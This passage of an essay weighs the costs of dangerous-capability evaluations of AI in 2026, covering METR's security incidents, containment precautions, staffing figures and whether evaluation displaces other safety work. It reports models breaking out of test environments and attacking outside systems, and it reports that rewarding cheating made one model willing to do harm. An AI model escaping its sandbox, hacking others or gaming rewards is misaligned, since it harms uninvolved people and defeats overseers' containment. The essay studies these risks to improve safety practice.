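Evaluators also attract human attackers, because they have access to models that the public can't use. METR (2026) disclosed that in March somebody stole one of its access keys and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks, though the key worked only for public models. In May, hackers probed METR's systems, possibly to get access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database that included some records from non-public models, but it believes the attackers never saw them. By the end of August, an initial scan had found no evidence that AI agents in METR's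 own tests had hacked anyone outside METR.

### Whether the tests are worth the accidents

In 2023, a member of ARC defended the GPT-4 tests by saying they were much less likely to lead to an AI takeover than releasing the model. The argument was reasonable for GPT-4, which soon had millions of users and could do little by itself. It is weaker for the 2026 cyber tests, because evaluators had removed safeguards that the public versions kept. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked what its models did. So testing created some risk that ordinary use of the same models would not have.

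Stopping the tests would remove only part of the risk, because developers also train models on difficult tasks in simulated environments, and a model could break out of one of those. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company paused its cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. A developer that abandoned capability tests but kept training would still need sealed environments and live monitoring, and would know less about which models needed them most.

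Developers also learned something about what caused the accidents. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could cheat. In later simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The company's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic concluded that rewarding a model for cheating can make it willing to do harm to finish a task, though it does not think this was the only cause of the incidents. AISI published its own analysis of why Mythos 5 attempted the attack in October.

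Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models without cyber safeguards to keep the internet off by default, confirm that each exercise has a solution, and monitor every run as it happens. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which remain clear even if someone has left a connection open. In that case, "You do not have internet access" would be false, and a model told this may conclude that whatever it finds is part of the simulation.

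These precautions make accidents less likely but can make a test less realistic. A model that can't download a common tool may fail an exercise that a real attacker would complete with the same model, and its score will understate the danger. Pausing evaluations can also limit what evaluators learn. AISI had suspended its riskiest cyber evaluations during the weeks when OpenAI was preparing to release Astra, and may have learned less about that model as a result.

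Testing has so far caused little known harm compared with a catastrophe that a good test might help prevent. But the harm is growing as models become more capable, and the people harmed had not agreed to take part. Evaluators can avoid much of this harm at moderate expense, so the incidents are a better argument for spending more on containment than for ending the tests.

### Counting people and money

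A critic would ideally show that evaluation displaces other safety work by comparing the people and money that go to evaluation, alignment research, security and advocacy. The public figures below are a poor substitute because each covers one organisation and they count different things.

| Figure | Who or what it counts | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| £100 million, British government, 2023 | Initial funding for its AI taskforce | How much went to testing |
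| Over 30 people, AISI, mid-2024 | All technical researchers | How many ran evaluations |
| About $71 million, METR, 2026 | Donors' commitments over six months | How many years it will cover, and for which work |
| About 150 people, Anthropic, spring 2026 | Product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy | How many worked on security |

Nobody can calculate evaluation's share of the field from these numbers. Even METR does not work only on evaluation. In late 2025 it divided its work into risk assessment, capabilities and monitoring. The capabilities team's work comes closest to dangerous capability evaluation. The monitoring team studies how well automated systems can watch an AI agent, which many people would call AI control research. A survey that counted all METR's staff under evaluation would therefore overstate how many people measure capabilities. Sorting people by task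 would require information that organisations rarely publish.

Other cases are just as hard to classify. Transluce's work on OpenAI's alignment tests could count as evaluation or as alignment research. Anthropic's 150 engineers would greatly increase any count of security staff, but the company moved them to security only temporarily. A critic and a defender of evaluation could therefore use the same list of names and calculate very different shares of people working on evaluation.

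### The next researcher

Where the next person should work depends on the marginal value of each kind of work, meaning what one more person or dollar would add. Even reliable shares would not show this. People often judge a field by its average value instead, which is everything it has achieved divided by the number of people who have worked in it.

Evaluation could have been an excellent investment in 2022 and a poor one now, because later evaluators may add less than earlier ones did. Suppose the first 20 evaluators contributed 10 units of safety each and the next 80 contributed 1 each, for an average of 2.8. If security engineers contribute 2 units each, evaluation has the higher average, but the next recruit should go into security, because another evaluator would add only about 1 unit.

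Additional evaluation work has plausibly become somewhat less valuable over time. ARC Evals helped shape the company frameworks early on, and nobody can repeat that contribution. By 2026 companies, governments and nonprofits were all testing frontier models, and another set of virology questions that every leading model passes would add little. One METR staff member has argued that companies' unwillingness to share information limits its work most. If so, hiring more evaluators won't solve that problem.

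The value of additional work probably varies a great deal between kinds of evaluation work. Evaluators still need harder tests and people to manage laboratory trials, and they have no settled way to assess loss of control. The critic of METR's chart would move people from measuring general ability to working on tests that imply a change in how companies should build AI, such as tests of how well overseers can monitor a model. After its security incidents, METR hired a security lead and planned to recruit a full-time security engineer. At some evaluators, adding someone who can contain a dangerous model may now be more valuable than adding another tester.

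### Where the evaluators came from

Displacement also depends on what evaluators and their funders would have done otherwise. In June 2023, when the chair of the future British institute, AISI, started work, his department employed one AI researcher. By February 2024, AISI had hired 23 researchers since October and recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford. By June 2024, it had more than 30 technical researchers (AISI, 2024).

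This supports the reply that evaluation brought new resources into AI safety. The British government wanted a way to understand advanced AI, and it seems unlikely that it would have given the same money to alignment researchers or campaigners for a pause instead. The institute also helped other safety work to grow, launching a programme in 2025 to fund alignment research.

The reply is weaker for senior staff than for money. Geoffrey Irving, one of the institute's research directors, had worked on alignment at DeepMind, so his move probably took time from that field. Barnes and Christiano had also worked on alignment before they turned to evaluation. The effect of hiring junior staff is harder to judge. Some might have joined an alignment team, but others might have stayed in universities or helped companies build more capable models, and hiring those people would have taken nothing from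 other safety work.

If three in ten evaluators would otherwise have done alignment research and the rest would have worked outside AI safety, moving all ten into evaluation is worthwhile as long as each does more than 30% as much good as they would in alignment. If nine in ten would have done alignment research, the threshold rises to 90%. The displacement argument is therefore strongest for experienced alignment researchers and donors who already support AI safety, and weakest for governments and people new to the field.

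Evidence of dangerous capabilities can also lead a company to move people into other safety work. Anthropic reassigned 150 engineers after deciding in early April 2026 that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, partly because Mythos had become capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers. The company doesn't say how much its test results contributed to that decision. By early summer, most of the teams had met the company's conditions for returning to their previous work.
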